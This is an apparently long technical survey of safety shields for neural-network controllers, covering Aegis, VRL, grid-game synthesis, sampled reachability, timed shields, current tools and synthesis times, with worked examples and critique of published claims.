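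Suppose the initial states are those with |x| and |y| up to 0.6. The largest value of 0.5x + y is then 0.9, at the corner x = y = 0.6, so the set contains all of them. If the limit is 0.7 instead, the corner x = y = 0.7 gives 1.05 and is a counterexample. A controller that pulled x back harder, so that x′ = 0.3x + y, would cover that corner.

When the admissible set contains every initial state, it is an inductive invariant for the linear controller, like φ in VRL. It also contains every state the controller can keep safe, whereas the sum-of-squares search may find an invariant much smaller than necessary. This advantage of restricting the problem to linear functions holds only for the linear model.

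The procedure does not always finish. The standard guarantee that it will, as Ossareh and Kolmanovsky state it, requires that the controlled system settle to rest and that its whole state can be worked out from the quantities that have limits. Nobody knows in advance how many steps the calculation will need, but it generally needs more when the system settles slowly. Shorter time steps also increase the number, because the system moves less in each of them. If the requirements never become redundant, Aegis stops without producing a shield. Shi and colleagues say that this did not happen on any of their eight systems.

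### Adjusting the controller

If some initial states lie outside the admissible set, Aegis simulates the linear controller from them and adjusts its coefficients. At each time step, it tries slightly higher and slightly lower coefficients, compares the resulting rewards from the environment, and moves the coefficients in the better direction. The comparison also includes a term for how much the change alters the action. The reward may not match the safety property exactly, so Aegis recomputes the admissible set after each round of adjustment.

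VRL instead moves the coefficients towards the network's actions. Shi and colleagues avoid this because the network may be unsafe, and a controller that copies it may have the same faults. Aegis therefore needs a reward function, which VRL's fitting step does not use, but its fallback controller does not depend on any particular network.

The loop stops only when one linear controller covers every initial state. It cannot add branches as VRL does, so Aegis could not produce a shield for a system that needed several. Shi and colleagues claim only that the method succeeds if the loop converges. Zhu and colleagues thought that a single linear program for the pendulum under the 23° rule might be impossible to find, and their own shield for it has three branches.

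The search may also be narrower than it needs to be. In the printed algorithm the trial change appears to be a single number added to every coefficient, which would let the coefficients move only together. The pendulum results fit this reading. Its first controller is

K = −1.90175022η + 0.99975035ω

and the refined one is

K = −1.91256926η + 0.98893131ω

Both coefficients have fallen by the same amount, 0.01081904. A search confined to one direction could easily miss a safe controller that a search over both coefficients would find.

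### Choosing the threshold

The threshold sets how much freedom the network has. At λ = 0 the linear controller decides everything, and with a very large λ the network does. Aegis looks for a value in between by minimising

log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations in simulation, I is the number of interventions, and V* is the number of interventions that were necessary, meaning that each prevented a violation. A good threshold has no violations and few needless interventions.

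Testing a threshold requires a batch of simulations with the network in the loop, so Aegis tries only a limited number, chosen by Bayesian optimisation. After each trial it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried threshold. It then tests the threshold with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

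This objective can favour a threshold that produced one violation over a threshold that produced none. One violation adds only about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and the second term can outweigh that because it can be anything less than 1. For example, a threshold with one violation and a ratio of 0.95 scores −0.26, which beats the −0.20 of a threshold with no violations and a ratio of 0.20. Two or more violations can never beat none, since the first term is then at least 1.10. An engineer could prevent this by rejecting any threshold that produced a violation.

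### The pendulum shield

The pendulum in this example starts with its angle within 20° and its angular velocity within 20° per second, and both must stay below 30. According to Shi and colleagues, the first controller failed at the corner where both equal 20, and after several refinements the admissible set covered every initial state. The optimisation then chose λ = 0.21988415. With rounded numbers, the whole shield is

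K = −1.9126η + 0.9889ω; apply K if |a − K| > 0.2199, and otherwise apply a.

Suppose that η is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, or about 11° and 6° per second if the shield works in radians. Then K is about −0.284, and the shield passes any action between about −0.504 and −0.064. If the network proposes −0.10, the action differs from K by 0.184 and the shield passes it. If the network proposes 0.00, the difference is 0.284 and the shield applies −0.284 instead. The calculation doesn't use the 30° limit, so the shield would allow the same departure of 0.2199 from the linear controller at 29° as when the rod is upright.

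The printed numbers do not support the claim that the refined controller covers every initial state. In the printed model, η changes at the rate 1.9027η − ω + a and ω changes at the rate η. The refined controller cancels almost all of the first expression, so from the corner at 20° and 20° per second the angle barely moves while ω keeps growing, passing 30° per second after about 0.5 seconds. If the printed matrix is instead meant to give the next state directly, the refined controller is safe from every initial state, but so is the first one, and there would have been no counterexample to repair. The printed equations may contain a mistake, but anyone who wanted to rely on this shield would have to recompute the admissible set from the original code.

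### What is proved and what is tested

The proof in Aegis covers the linear controller acting alone on the linear model. It does not cover the network's actions, although the network acts most of the time in use. Zhu and colleagues warned that a safety proof for a simple program does not automatically extend to the network it stands in for, which is why their shield checks each predicted state. The Aegis shield does not, so a series of accepted actions, each within λ of the linear controller's choice, can take the system out of the admissible set. If the shield then intervenes, the linear controller takes over in a state from which, on the linear model, it will eventually break a limit.

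The evidence that the switching rule works is therefore experimental. Shi and colleagues ran each of their eight systems 1,000 times for 5,000 time steps and found no violations with the full method. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The averages across the eight systems were:

| Controller | Runs with a violation, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 79 |
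| Shield with the first linear controller, not refined | 43 |
| Shield with the refined controller and a random threshold | 117 |
| Full Aegis shield | 0 |

The 117 is the most informative of these figures because the network alone failed only 79 times. Shi and colleagues explain that a badly chosen threshold can let unsafe actions through, but that alone should not make the shielded system do worse than the network. The switching itself must have caused some of the failures, even though one of the two controllers had passed the safety check. They note elsewhere that an intervention changes the system's path and can create new dangers. They give no breakdown by system and do not say how they drew the random thresholds, so a few very bad values could account for much of the average. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a proof about the linear controller does not make the shield safe.

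The same experiment suggests that the zero depends heavily on the threshold λ. Aegis chose λ by simulating one particular network, so the tests support only that network with that threshold. A retrained network would need at least new tests and perhaps a new threshold. Shi and colleagues' claim that their shields ensure safety "at all times" is stronger than their evidence supports.

There are at least two ways to close the gap, neither of which Aegis uses. The simpler is to keep the admissible set and check the predicted next state against it, as VRL does with its invariant. The set is a list of linear inequalities, so the check could still take fairly little computation, and the induction from the pendulum example would then hold on the linear model for any network. But the shield would again need a model at run time.

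The other approach is to prove that the threshold itself is safe. Any action that the shield accepts equals K plus some difference w, with |w| ≤ λ, and the shield's own action is the case w = 0. In the linear model, the network therefore acts as a bounded disturbance. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (Dey and Bhasin, 2024) shows how to compute the largest set that a system under linear control never leaves, whatever the disturbance within that bound. If that set contained every initial state, the switching rule would be safe for every network.

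In the invented system above, suppose that the action enters through y, so that y′ = 0.4y + w. A steady disturbance of λ would eventually hold x at about 3.33λ, so no threshold above 0.3 can be proved safe. For initial values of x and y up to 0.6, the proof succeeds for thresholds up to about 0.29. In simulation with a well-behaved network, a much larger threshold might appear safe, because such a network would never push in the worst direction for long. Requiring a proof would therefore probably make the shield less permissive. Dey and Bhasin also let the matrices of the model vary within known bounds, which could account for part of the error in a linear approximation. They do not discuss neural networks, and nobody appears to have tried the method on an Aegis shield.

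### Convex limits and linear dynamics

Aegis requires the safe region to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two safe states is also safe. In practice, the region must be the set of states that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, because the linear programs cannot handle anything else. This rules out a drone that has to fly around a pillar, since its safe region has a hole in it.

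Shi and colleagues defend the assumption that the set of safe states is convex in two ways. They argue first that many real limits, such as those on speed, acceleration or joint angle, are convex, which is reasonable and true of the systems they tested. They also say that VRL makes the same assumption, but this seems to be a mistake. VRL's set of valid certificates is convex, but its set of safe states need not be. For example, the certificate E = 1.1 − x² − y² is positive throughout a disc of radius 1, so it could in principle prove that a system stays out of the disc.

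It may also be possible to relax the requirement without giving up linear programming. *A Reference Governor for linear systems with polynomial constraints* (2021) computes admissible sets for polynomial limits by adding new variables to the state. If the next value of x is 0.5x + y, the next value of x² is 0.25x² + xy + y², which is linear in x², xy and y². Treating these products as variables makes a quadratic limit linear. However, the number of variables grows quickly with the polynomial's degree, and the underlying system must still be linear.

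The assumption of linear dynamics is harder to avoid. Shi and colleagues defend it by noting that linear models are common in control engineering, that the systems they tested are themselves nonlinear, and that the measured errors were tiny. They accept that the method may not work for a wider class of nonlinear systems. The assumption is mild for a pendulum limited to 30°, where a model linearised at the upright position overstates the pull of gravity by at most about 5%. It would be a bad assumption for the Duffing oscillator, because a model linearised at rest omits the cubic term. At x = 2.5 the real spring pulls about seven times as hard as that model predicts, so an admissible set computed from it would prove very little about the oscillator.

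More recent work replaces the linear model with one learned from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, so the shield's guarantee becomes probabilistic. The paper considers a target of 99.99% safety at each step and calculates that checking it by random sampling would take about 46,000 samples, so it uses a faster analytic approximation. Even at that target, about 39% of runs of 5,000 steps would include a failure if the risks at different steps were independent and each as high as the bound allows.

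## Computing a shield by solving a game on a grid

VRL fits its fallback controller to a trained network, and Aegis chooses its threshold by simulating one. The grid method uses no information from the network. It divides the state space into a finite number of cells, works out which cells each action can lead to, and discards every cell from which safety can't be guaranteed. The remaining cells form the trusted set, and the shield permits every action that is sure to keep the system inside it.

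### The game and its fixed point

The method treats safety as a game between two players. In each turn the controller picks an action, and an opponent then picks the next cell from all those the action could lead to. The controller wins if play never enters an unsafe cell. The opponent represents everything the controller does not decide, such as wind, friction or other vehicles. A controller that can win against the opponent's worst choices is also safe against any milder behaviour within the same bounds. Corsi and colleagues, for example, let the opponent shift a small robot's position by up to 0.01 units in each direction and its heading by up to 0.02 radians in every time step.

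Write Post(C, a) for the set of cells from which the opponent can choose after action a in cell C. The computation is then:

1. Let S be the set of all safe cells.
2. Remove from S every cell that has no action a with Post(C, a) entirely inside S.
3. If step 2 removed anything, repeat it with the smaller S. Otherwise stop.

Several passes may be necessary because removing one cell can leave another without a safe action. Every pass except the last removes at least one cell, so the procedure must end. The result, W, is a fixed point, so another pass would leave it unchanged. The shield permits action a in cell C exactly when Post(C, a) lies inside W.

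*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) organises the same calculation more efficiently. When a state loses its last safe action, the algorithm goes back to the states that lead there and deletes the actions responsible. It deletes each action from each state at most once, so it does not have to re-examine the whole grid in every pass.

If W contains every initial state, it is an inductive invariant like φ in the pendulum example, and the fallback controller can be any rule that picks a permitted action. If W leaves out an initial state, no shield on that grid can guarantee safety from that state, and the engineer needs a finer grid, a more precise model or a machine with better brakes.

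### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle has d free cells between it and a wall, and a speed v from 0 to 3. In each time step it may raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than d. Before the first pass, every state (d, v) with d ≥ 0 counts as safe.

At speeds 0 and 1, the vehicle can stop at once. At speed 2, it can at best brake to 1 and move one cell, so it needs d of at least 1. At speed 3, it can at best brake to 2 and move two cells, so it needs d of at least 2. The first pass removes the states that fall short of these distances. In the second pass, a vehicle at speed 3 with d = 2 can at best brake to speed 2 with d = 0, a state the first pass removed from S, so the minimum at speed 3 rises to 3. The third pass changes nothing.

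| Speed v | Minimum d at the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With distances from 0 to 9 there are 40 states, and the procedure removes four of them. The final minimum is v(v − 1)/2, the distance the vehicle covers while braking to a stop. It is a little shorter than the earlier car's v²/2 because this vehicle slows down before it moves in each step.

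The shield therefore permits a new speed of 1 only if d is at least 1, a new speed of 2 only if d is at least 3, and a new speed of 3 only if d is at least 6. Suppose the vehicle is at speed 2 with five free cells ahead (d = 5), and the network proposes accelerating to 3. The vehicle would move to d = 2. Braking to speed 2 would then bring it to d = 0, and it would hit the wall on the next step even if it braked to speed 1. The shield blocks the acceleration but still allows the vehicle to keep its speed or brake.

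A disturbance makes the shield more restrictive. If a moving vehicle may slide one cell further than intended on a slippery road, the same procedure gives minimum distances of 2 at speed 2 and 5 at speed 3. The vehicle then needs nine free cells, instead of six, before it may accelerate to 3. The shield applies these limits even if slides are rare, because the opponent may choose one in every step.

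### Why no safe shield on the same grid permits more

This shield is maximally permissive for its grid, meaning that no other safe shield on the same grid permits an action that this one blocks. Whatever the controller does, the opponent can reach an unsafe cell in one step from any cell removed in the first pass. From a cell removed in the second pass, it can reach either an unsafe cell or one from which it wins in the next step. The same reasoning applies to later passes, so the opponent can force a failure from every removed cell. The shield blocks an action only if that action could let the opponent enter an unsafe or removed cell, so a shield that permitted a blocked action could not guarantee safety.

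Corsi and colleagues prove that such a shield intervenes only when a disturbance could otherwise push the system out of W. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proves a similar result for finite games, and that result holds whichever safe strategy supplies the replacement actions.

VRL imitates the network partly to make its invariant more likely to contain the states where the network operates. Solving the game makes imitation unnecessary, because W already contains every cell from which some controller on the grid can guarantee safety. The shield can therefore be ready before anyone trains a network, and neither W nor the list of permitted actions depends on the network.

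The theory doesn't determine which permitted action the shield should substitute. Corsi and colleagues choose the one closest to the network's proposal, but call the best choice an open problem. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing the replacement, using a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. With random replacements, the shield intervened 13.5 times on average. A rule trained to minimise interventions reduced this to 11.4 but increased the driving cost by 3.7%, while a rule trained to minimise the cost reduced it by 5.3% but needed 17.4 interventions. Even when each intervention is necessary at the time, the total depends on where earlier interventions sent the car, and the rule with the fewest interventions did not have the lowest driving cost.

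### From a continuous machine to a grid

A pendulum or a real car has infinitely many states, so each cell of its grid covers a range of them. Post(C, a) must include every cell that any state in C could reach under action a and any allowed disturbance. In effect, the opponent chooses both the disturbance and the system's position within the cell. This keeps the shield safe but makes it more cautious than the real system needs. Corsi and colleagues therefore describe their shields as maximally permissive only with respect to the grid.

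The procedure can remove every cell, even when safe states exist. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes an oscillator whose state circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the middle. Any state outside the obstacle will therefore always be safe. The paper divides the state space into a grid of 16 square cells, and the state turns by 1.2 radians in each time step. The cells that touch the obstacle are unsafe. Each neighbouring cell contains some state that moves into an unsafe cell, so the procedure removes that neighbouring cell too, and after a few passes no cells are left.

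A finer grid reduces the problem, but halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by four with two state variables and by 64 with six. The list of actions must also be finite. Corsi and colleagues' robot has five forward speeds and 17 turning rates, which makes 85 actions. A network with a continuous output, like the pendulum's, would have to choose from such a list or have its output rounded. The game also includes only the states at the ends of time steps, so a fast machine might pass through a thin obstacle between steps unless the model accounts for this.

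For the guarantee to hold, the computed Post(C, a) must include every reachable cell. Corsi and colleagues ensure this by over-approximation, using their tool Mascot-SDS to compute a set that includes all the reachable cells and perhaps some others. The extra cells only give the opponent more choices, so the shield may block harmless actions but remains safe. However, over-approximation can be slow, and an exact calculation is often impossible. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball, reachability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case which states are reachable.

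### Finding the reachable cells by sampling

Brorholt and colleagues replace this calculation with simulation. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate every action from each point for one time step, and record the cells where the simulations end. With two state variables and n = 4, this takes 16 simulations per cell and action. Where chance affects the outcome, they either sample the random quantity as an extra dimension or, if they know its worst value, use that.

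The main example is a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, a player chooses whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only when the ball is at least four metres up. The shield must keep the ball from ever coming to rest. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce, and 15% is the worst case.

Sampling can miss a reachable cell. If that cell lies outside W, the opponent in the game has too few choices, and the synthesis may classify an unsafe action as safe. This is the opposite error to over-approximation, and it breaks the induction on which the guarantee depends. Brorholt and colleagues found a run in which the shield failed with cells 0.02 wide and n = 2, but found no failure in a million runs with n = 4.

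The evidence for such a shield is therefore statistical. At 99% confidence, a million runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about five in a million. For the ball, the paper gives a stricter bound of about one in a million, which that number of runs cannot support. A random agent chose the actions in these tests, on the grounds that a trained one might behave too safely to test the shield much. This is sensible, but the measured rate applies only to the random agent. A trained network might steer more often towards the few cells where sampling missed something, so the result doesn't extend to every network as a proof would.

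The errors can offset each other, as they did in another of Brorholt and colleagues' systems, an electrical converter that raises a voltage. With cells 0.05 wide and n = 2, they obtained a shield that never failed in testing. With n = 3 or n = 4, the additional simulations revealed more choices for the opponent, and the initial state became unsafe in the game. A complete list of reachable cells would have given the same result, so the shield existed only because the list was incomplete. It probably still worked because the grid exaggerates the opponent's power, so a missing transition need not correspond to a real danger. Brorholt and colleagues explain their good results in general in a similar way, but nobody can rely on this effect in advance.

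They also computed a shield for the ball by over-approximation, using the reachability tool JuliaReach. This took 41 hours, while sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid, even though the ball's simple equations of motion suit JuliaReach. The two shields were largely the same, but the one from JuliaReach was slightly more cautious. On the coarser grid, with cells 0.02 wide, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy existed, whereas sampling produced a shield that passed its tests.

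### Changing the coordinates

A square grid fails for the oscillator because the system's state moves in circles. Brorholt and colleagues therefore describe the state by its angle and radius rather than by Cartesian coordinates. The radius never changes, so a cell that lies wholly outside the obstacle leads only to cells at the same radius. The procedure then removes only the cells that touch the obstacle, even on a coarse grid.

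To find Post(C, a) in the new coordinates, the method converts the states in C back to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics, and converts the results to the new coordinates. A shield that is safe in the new coordinates is provably safe for the original system too, whatever the transformation. If a transformation gives two states the same coordinates, the calculation follows both, which can make the shield more cautious but not unsafe.

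For the bouncing ball, they replace the height p with the mechanical energy per kilogram,

E = 9.81p + v²/2

which stays constant while the ball is in the air. A ball at rest five metres up has E = 49.05. A tenth of a second later, it is at 4.951 metres and falling at 0.981 metres per second, and E is still 49.05. With E and v as coordinates, 650 cells were enough, compared with 520,000 for height and velocity, and the synthesis time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The second coordinate matters too. When they used E and p, the procedure marked every cell unsafe, because energy and height determine how fast the ball is moving but not whether it is rising or falling.

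These transformations depend on knowing a quantity that the motion preserves. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the researchers knew of no useful one, so they derived a transformation from the game itself. They ran only three passes on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, which was too coarse to leave any safe cells if they ran the procedure to the end. The surviving region had a curved shape, and they fitted a cubic polynomial along its middle:

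q(θ) = −141.70θ³ − 4.55θ

where θ is the pole's angle. Measuring the angular velocity relative to this curve made the region flatter and easier to cover with rectangles. The saving was much smaller, from 900 cells to 400.

The comparisons are approximate, because the researchers chose the grids by eye to make the shields look similar, and neither shield in a pair permits everything the other does. Their soundness theorem would carry over a strict guarantee from a grid that over-approximates the reachable cells, but they computed those cells by sampling, so the shields in these experiments have only statistical support.

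### Rules about timing and force

The safety rules so far concern where the machine is at the end of each time step, but some rules concern exact times. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a light that must stay on for between one and five time units after someone switches it on. They write such rules as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and solve the game with Uppaal Tiga. The clocks run continuously, and the tool handles ranges of clock values symbolically, so it doesn't need a fixed time step or sampling.

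A timed shield treats waiting as an action, so it can handle a controller that proposes nothing, which an ordinary shield that checks proposed actions could not. If the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions, the list includes waiting only while a delay is safe. Once waiting is no longer listed, the controller must act immediately. If the shield instead corrects the controller's outputs, it passes them on until one would break the rule or any further delay would make a violation unavoidable, and then it can act by itself.

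Bloem and colleagues tested timed shields on a line of simulated cars that had to stay more than five metres apart. With ten cars, the trained controller crashed in 983 of 1,000 runs without a shield and in none with one. They also show how to synthesise a shield that returns control after a fault, either eventually or within a fixed time. This method assumes a single, temporary fault of a known type, and in some cases no such shield exists.

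To limit force, a shield has to remember earlier positions, because acceleration depends on three successive positions and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on four. Rules about speed have order one, those about acceleration order two, and those about jerk order three. Cano and colleagues show that a shield for a rule of order k has to remember the k most recent positions, including the present one, and that fewer are not enough in general. The vehicle's distance and speed together give two positions, which is enough for a limit on acceleration.

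Now suppose that, to protect its passengers from a jolt, the vehicle may not brake in the step after it accelerates. A vehicle that has just accelerated to speed 3 must hold that speed for one step, so it needs six free cells, while one that has already held speed 3 for a step needs only three. The shield must therefore also store the last change of speed, which multiplies the number of states. To limit this growth, Cano and colleagues first solve the game under the simpler rules and discard every sequence of positions that already loses. This does not change the resulting shield. In some of their tests it eliminated about 90% of the candidate sequences before the later stages, and in others it eliminated none.

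### Current tools

Several tools now solve these games automatically. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool for sampled grids, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to standard training software. The guarantees differ:

| Tool | Systems it handles | Guarantee |
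|---|---|---|
| Mascot-SDS | Continuous states with bounded disturbances | Deterministic, if the model is correct |
| Uppaal Tiga | Rules with clocks | Deterministic, if the model is correct |
| Uppaal Coshy | Continuous motion, sudden changes and chance | Statistical evidence from simulation |
| TempestPy, threshold above zero | Finite models with chance | Probabilistic: a limit on the risk of each action |
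| TempestPy, threshold zero, no time limit | Finite models with chance or opponents | Deterministic, if the model is correct and the initial state is winnable |

Uppaal Coshy aims to produce deterministic shields, which exclude unsafe states altogether, but the evidence that they do so is statistical. The tool handles chance less systematically than the group's earlier method, because it draws random outcomes m times from each sample point and can miss rare ones. With two state variables, n = 3 and m = 20, it runs 180 simulations per cell and action. If these simulations are independent, an outcome with a probability of 1% has about a 16% chance of never appearing. On four example systems, Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000, which at 99% confidence still allows a failure rate of up to about 5 in 10,000.

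The user of Uppaal Coshy also makes choices that affect safety. The user may declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe, or have the tool determine this by sampling. Declaring it safe gives a more permissive shield, but that shield gives no protection once the system leaves the grid. The user may also leave variables out of the grid to save cells, and the tool then fixes each of them at its initial value. This is harmless for a variable that only records cost, but leaving out one that affects the motion can make the shield unsafe. The tool can also merge neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions. This reduced the ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions without changing any decision, making it easier to store on a small embedded computer.

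TempestPy calculates the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code sets this threshold at 5% over the next 15 steps. As with other probabilistic shields of this kind, the threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over a run. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, and a few violations occurred even with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%.

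With a threshold of zero and no time limit, the shield permits only actions after which the controller can guarantee that the system never reaches an unsafe state. This is the same problem as the fixed-point game. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero for an agent that had to avoid a patrolling adversary, and assumed the adversary could make the worst possible moves. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones instead of stopping, so safety is guaranteed only if the system starts in a state from which the controller can win.

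TempestPy removes much of the programming work, but the user must still supply a model and a function that translates the network's observations into the model's states. For MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, the researchers generate a model automatically that matches the environment by construction, so the user needs no translation function. For other systems, a mistake in the model or the function could make the shield allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which for now restricts it to small models.

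## How long synthesis takes and what drives the time

For a system with a few state variables, synthesising a shield usually takes minutes. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues ran VRL on a desktop computer for 15 systems. The times ranged from 41 to 1,217 seconds, with a median of 168. Shi and colleagues later ran VRL and Aegis on a server for eight systems, ten times each. VRL took 337 seconds on average and Aegis took 112.

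The times for grid shields vary much more, because the user chooses the number of cells. The fastest recent times come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a close relative of the grid game. It starts with a function ℓ of the state that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. Working backwards in time, it computes for each grid point the lowest value of ℓ that the worst disturbance can force within a chosen period, even if the controller acts as well as possible. A shield then keeps the system where this value is positive. Engineers used to compute these values offline, typically in minutes to hours. Weekly and Bayen (2026) computed them in milliseconds on a graphics card in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*.

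| Method | Source and year | Hardware | Problems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL | Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Desktop, Intel i7-8700 | 15 systems, 2 to 18 variables | 41 to 1,217 s |
| VRL | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | Server, Intel Xeon E5-2698 | 8 systems, 2 to 7 variables | 28 to 676 s |
| Aegis | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | The same server | The same 8 systems | 14 to 254 s |
| Sampled grid | Brorholt and colleagues, 2023 | AMD Ryzen 7 5700X | 4 systems, 190,000 to 7 million cells | 41 s to 5 h 23 min |
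| Sampled grid, new coordinates | Brorholt and colleagues, 2024 | Not stated | 3 systems, 400 to 27,300 cells | 0.2 to 10 s |
| Uppaal Coshy | Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | 4 systems, 168 to 1.4 million cells | 0.1 to 1,430 s |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Weekly and Bayen, 2026 | Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada graphics card | 2 to 4 variables, 40,000 to 6.8 million cells | 7 to 222 ms |

The last row covers an easier task than the others because Weekly and Bayen compute safety only over a limited period, two seconds in their main three-variable example. The other methods aim for safety over unlimited time.

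### Why these times do not rank the methods

On the four-car platoon, a line of cars that must keep safe distances, Aegis was 1.3 times as fast as VRL when Shi and colleagues ran both on their server, taking 117 seconds against VRL's 149. Zhu and colleagues had reported 609 seconds for VRL on their desktop, and using that figure instead would make Aegis appear five times as fast.

The change of machine does not explain all such differences. VRL was also faster on the server for the quadcopter, the pendulum and the cart-pole, but it was slower for the self-driving car, taking 281 seconds instead of 185. The two groups used different networks and sometimes different problems under the same name. For example, the platoon has eight state variables in one paper and seven in the other.

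The cart-pole is a more extreme case. VRL took 998 seconds in 2019, whereas Brorholt and colleagues computed a grid shield in about half a second. Their safety rule limits only the angle of the pole, so they could leave the cart's position and velocity out of the grid. Zhu and colleagues also required the cart to stay within 0.3 metres of its starting point. VRL also proves its result, while the grid shield relies on sampling.

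Synthesis time also depends on the software. Weekly and Bayen's solver took 0.22 seconds on their largest four-variable problem, while an established library took 3.9 seconds on the same graphics card. With default settings, their solver marked a region as unsafe that was about 7% smaller than the library's, mainly because the programs treat the edge of the grid differently. After they aligned the settings, the regions agreed to within 0.6%. For a shield, such differences matter more than speed, because a shield whose unsafe region is too small allows unsafe actions.

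The most reliable comparison in the table is between Aegis and VRL, because both ran on the same server. Aegis was faster on all eight systems, by factors of 1.3 to 6.5, although its proof covers less.

### State variables and branches

Synthesis took 185 seconds or less for ten of Zhu and colleagues' 15 systems. These ten all have at most four variables and at most two branches. Synthesis took more than 600 seconds for the other five, each of which has at least eight variables or at least three branches.

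| System | Variables | Branches | VRL synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum, 23° rule | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |

The number of variables alone doesn't predict synthesis time well, since the pendulum took almost twice as long as a system with 18 variables. Branches are slow to synthesise because VRL has to fit and prove a program for each one, usually after failing on larger boxes of initial states. If the loop halves the box twice before a proof succeeds, that branch requires three fits and three proof attempts. Zhu and colleagues give only total times, so the number of failed attempts is unknown, but differences in that number could explain how the quadcopter finished in about a minute despite needing two branches.

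More variables make each proof larger. A degree-four certificate has 15 coefficients with two variables, 495 with eight and 7,315 with 18. A grid grows much faster. With 31 points per variable, a four-variable grid has about 920,000 points. An eight-variable grid would have 850 billion, and storing one single-precision number for each would take 3.4 terabytes. Weekly and Bayen therefore treat four variables as the practical ceiling for their solver, and say they have reduced the constants but not the exponential growth.

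It is therefore worth leaving out every variable that the safety rule does not depend on, which Pranger and Könighofer recommend as the first step of synthesis. The original cart-pole grid, for example, has 900 cells for two variables, but would have 810,000 with all four variables at the same resolution.

Another option is to divide the problem. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a model into connected parts and synthesise shields for them in parallel. They report that this is more efficient and preserves the shield's properties, but the problem must divide naturally and the parts must share information where they meet.

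There is less evidence about larger systems. Shi and colleagues write that Xiong and Jagannathan's method can handle hundreds of dimensions, but that its shields occasionally let unsafe commands pass. VRL's median of 168 seconds comes from systems on which it always finished. It often timed out for Xiong and Jagannathan, so the median probably underestimates the time needed for a new problem.

### The degree of the certificate

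Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the certificate on three systems, with a two-hour limit. The times below are for verification only. The number of variables and the degree determine the coefficient counts.

| System | Degree | Coefficients | Verification time | Interventions | Run-time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | Failed within 2 h | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
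| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | 15 | Failed within 2 h | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 70 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | 735,471 | Failed within 2 h | – | – |

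The pendulum probably failed at degree two because no certificate of that degree was good enough, and the loop kept trying smaller boxes until time ran out. Slow solving is a less likely cause, since the solver has only six coefficients to find and each attempt should be quick. The platoon probably failed at degree eight because the problem is so large. The matrix Q in the sum-of-squares search has at least 153 rows at degree four and at least 4,845 at degree eight.

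On the two small systems, moving from degree four to degree eight added about a second. Much of the remaining time may be fixed overhead, such as starting the software. Starting at degree four therefore makes sense for a system of this size, since too low a degree can waste hours and a higher degree than necessary adds very little synthesis time.

A higher degree can still increase the shield's runtime overhead. At degree eight, the pendulum's shield intervened 24% less often than at degree four, with only slightly more overhead. The self-driving car's shield intervened only 4% less often, and its overhead nearly quadrupled.

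Subtracting these verification times from the total synthesis times would give a poor estimate of how long VRL spends on fitting, because the set-ups of the two experiments must have differed considerably. The pendulum's degree-four shield intervened 65 times in the main experiment and 40,542 times in this one.

### Grid resolution and sampling

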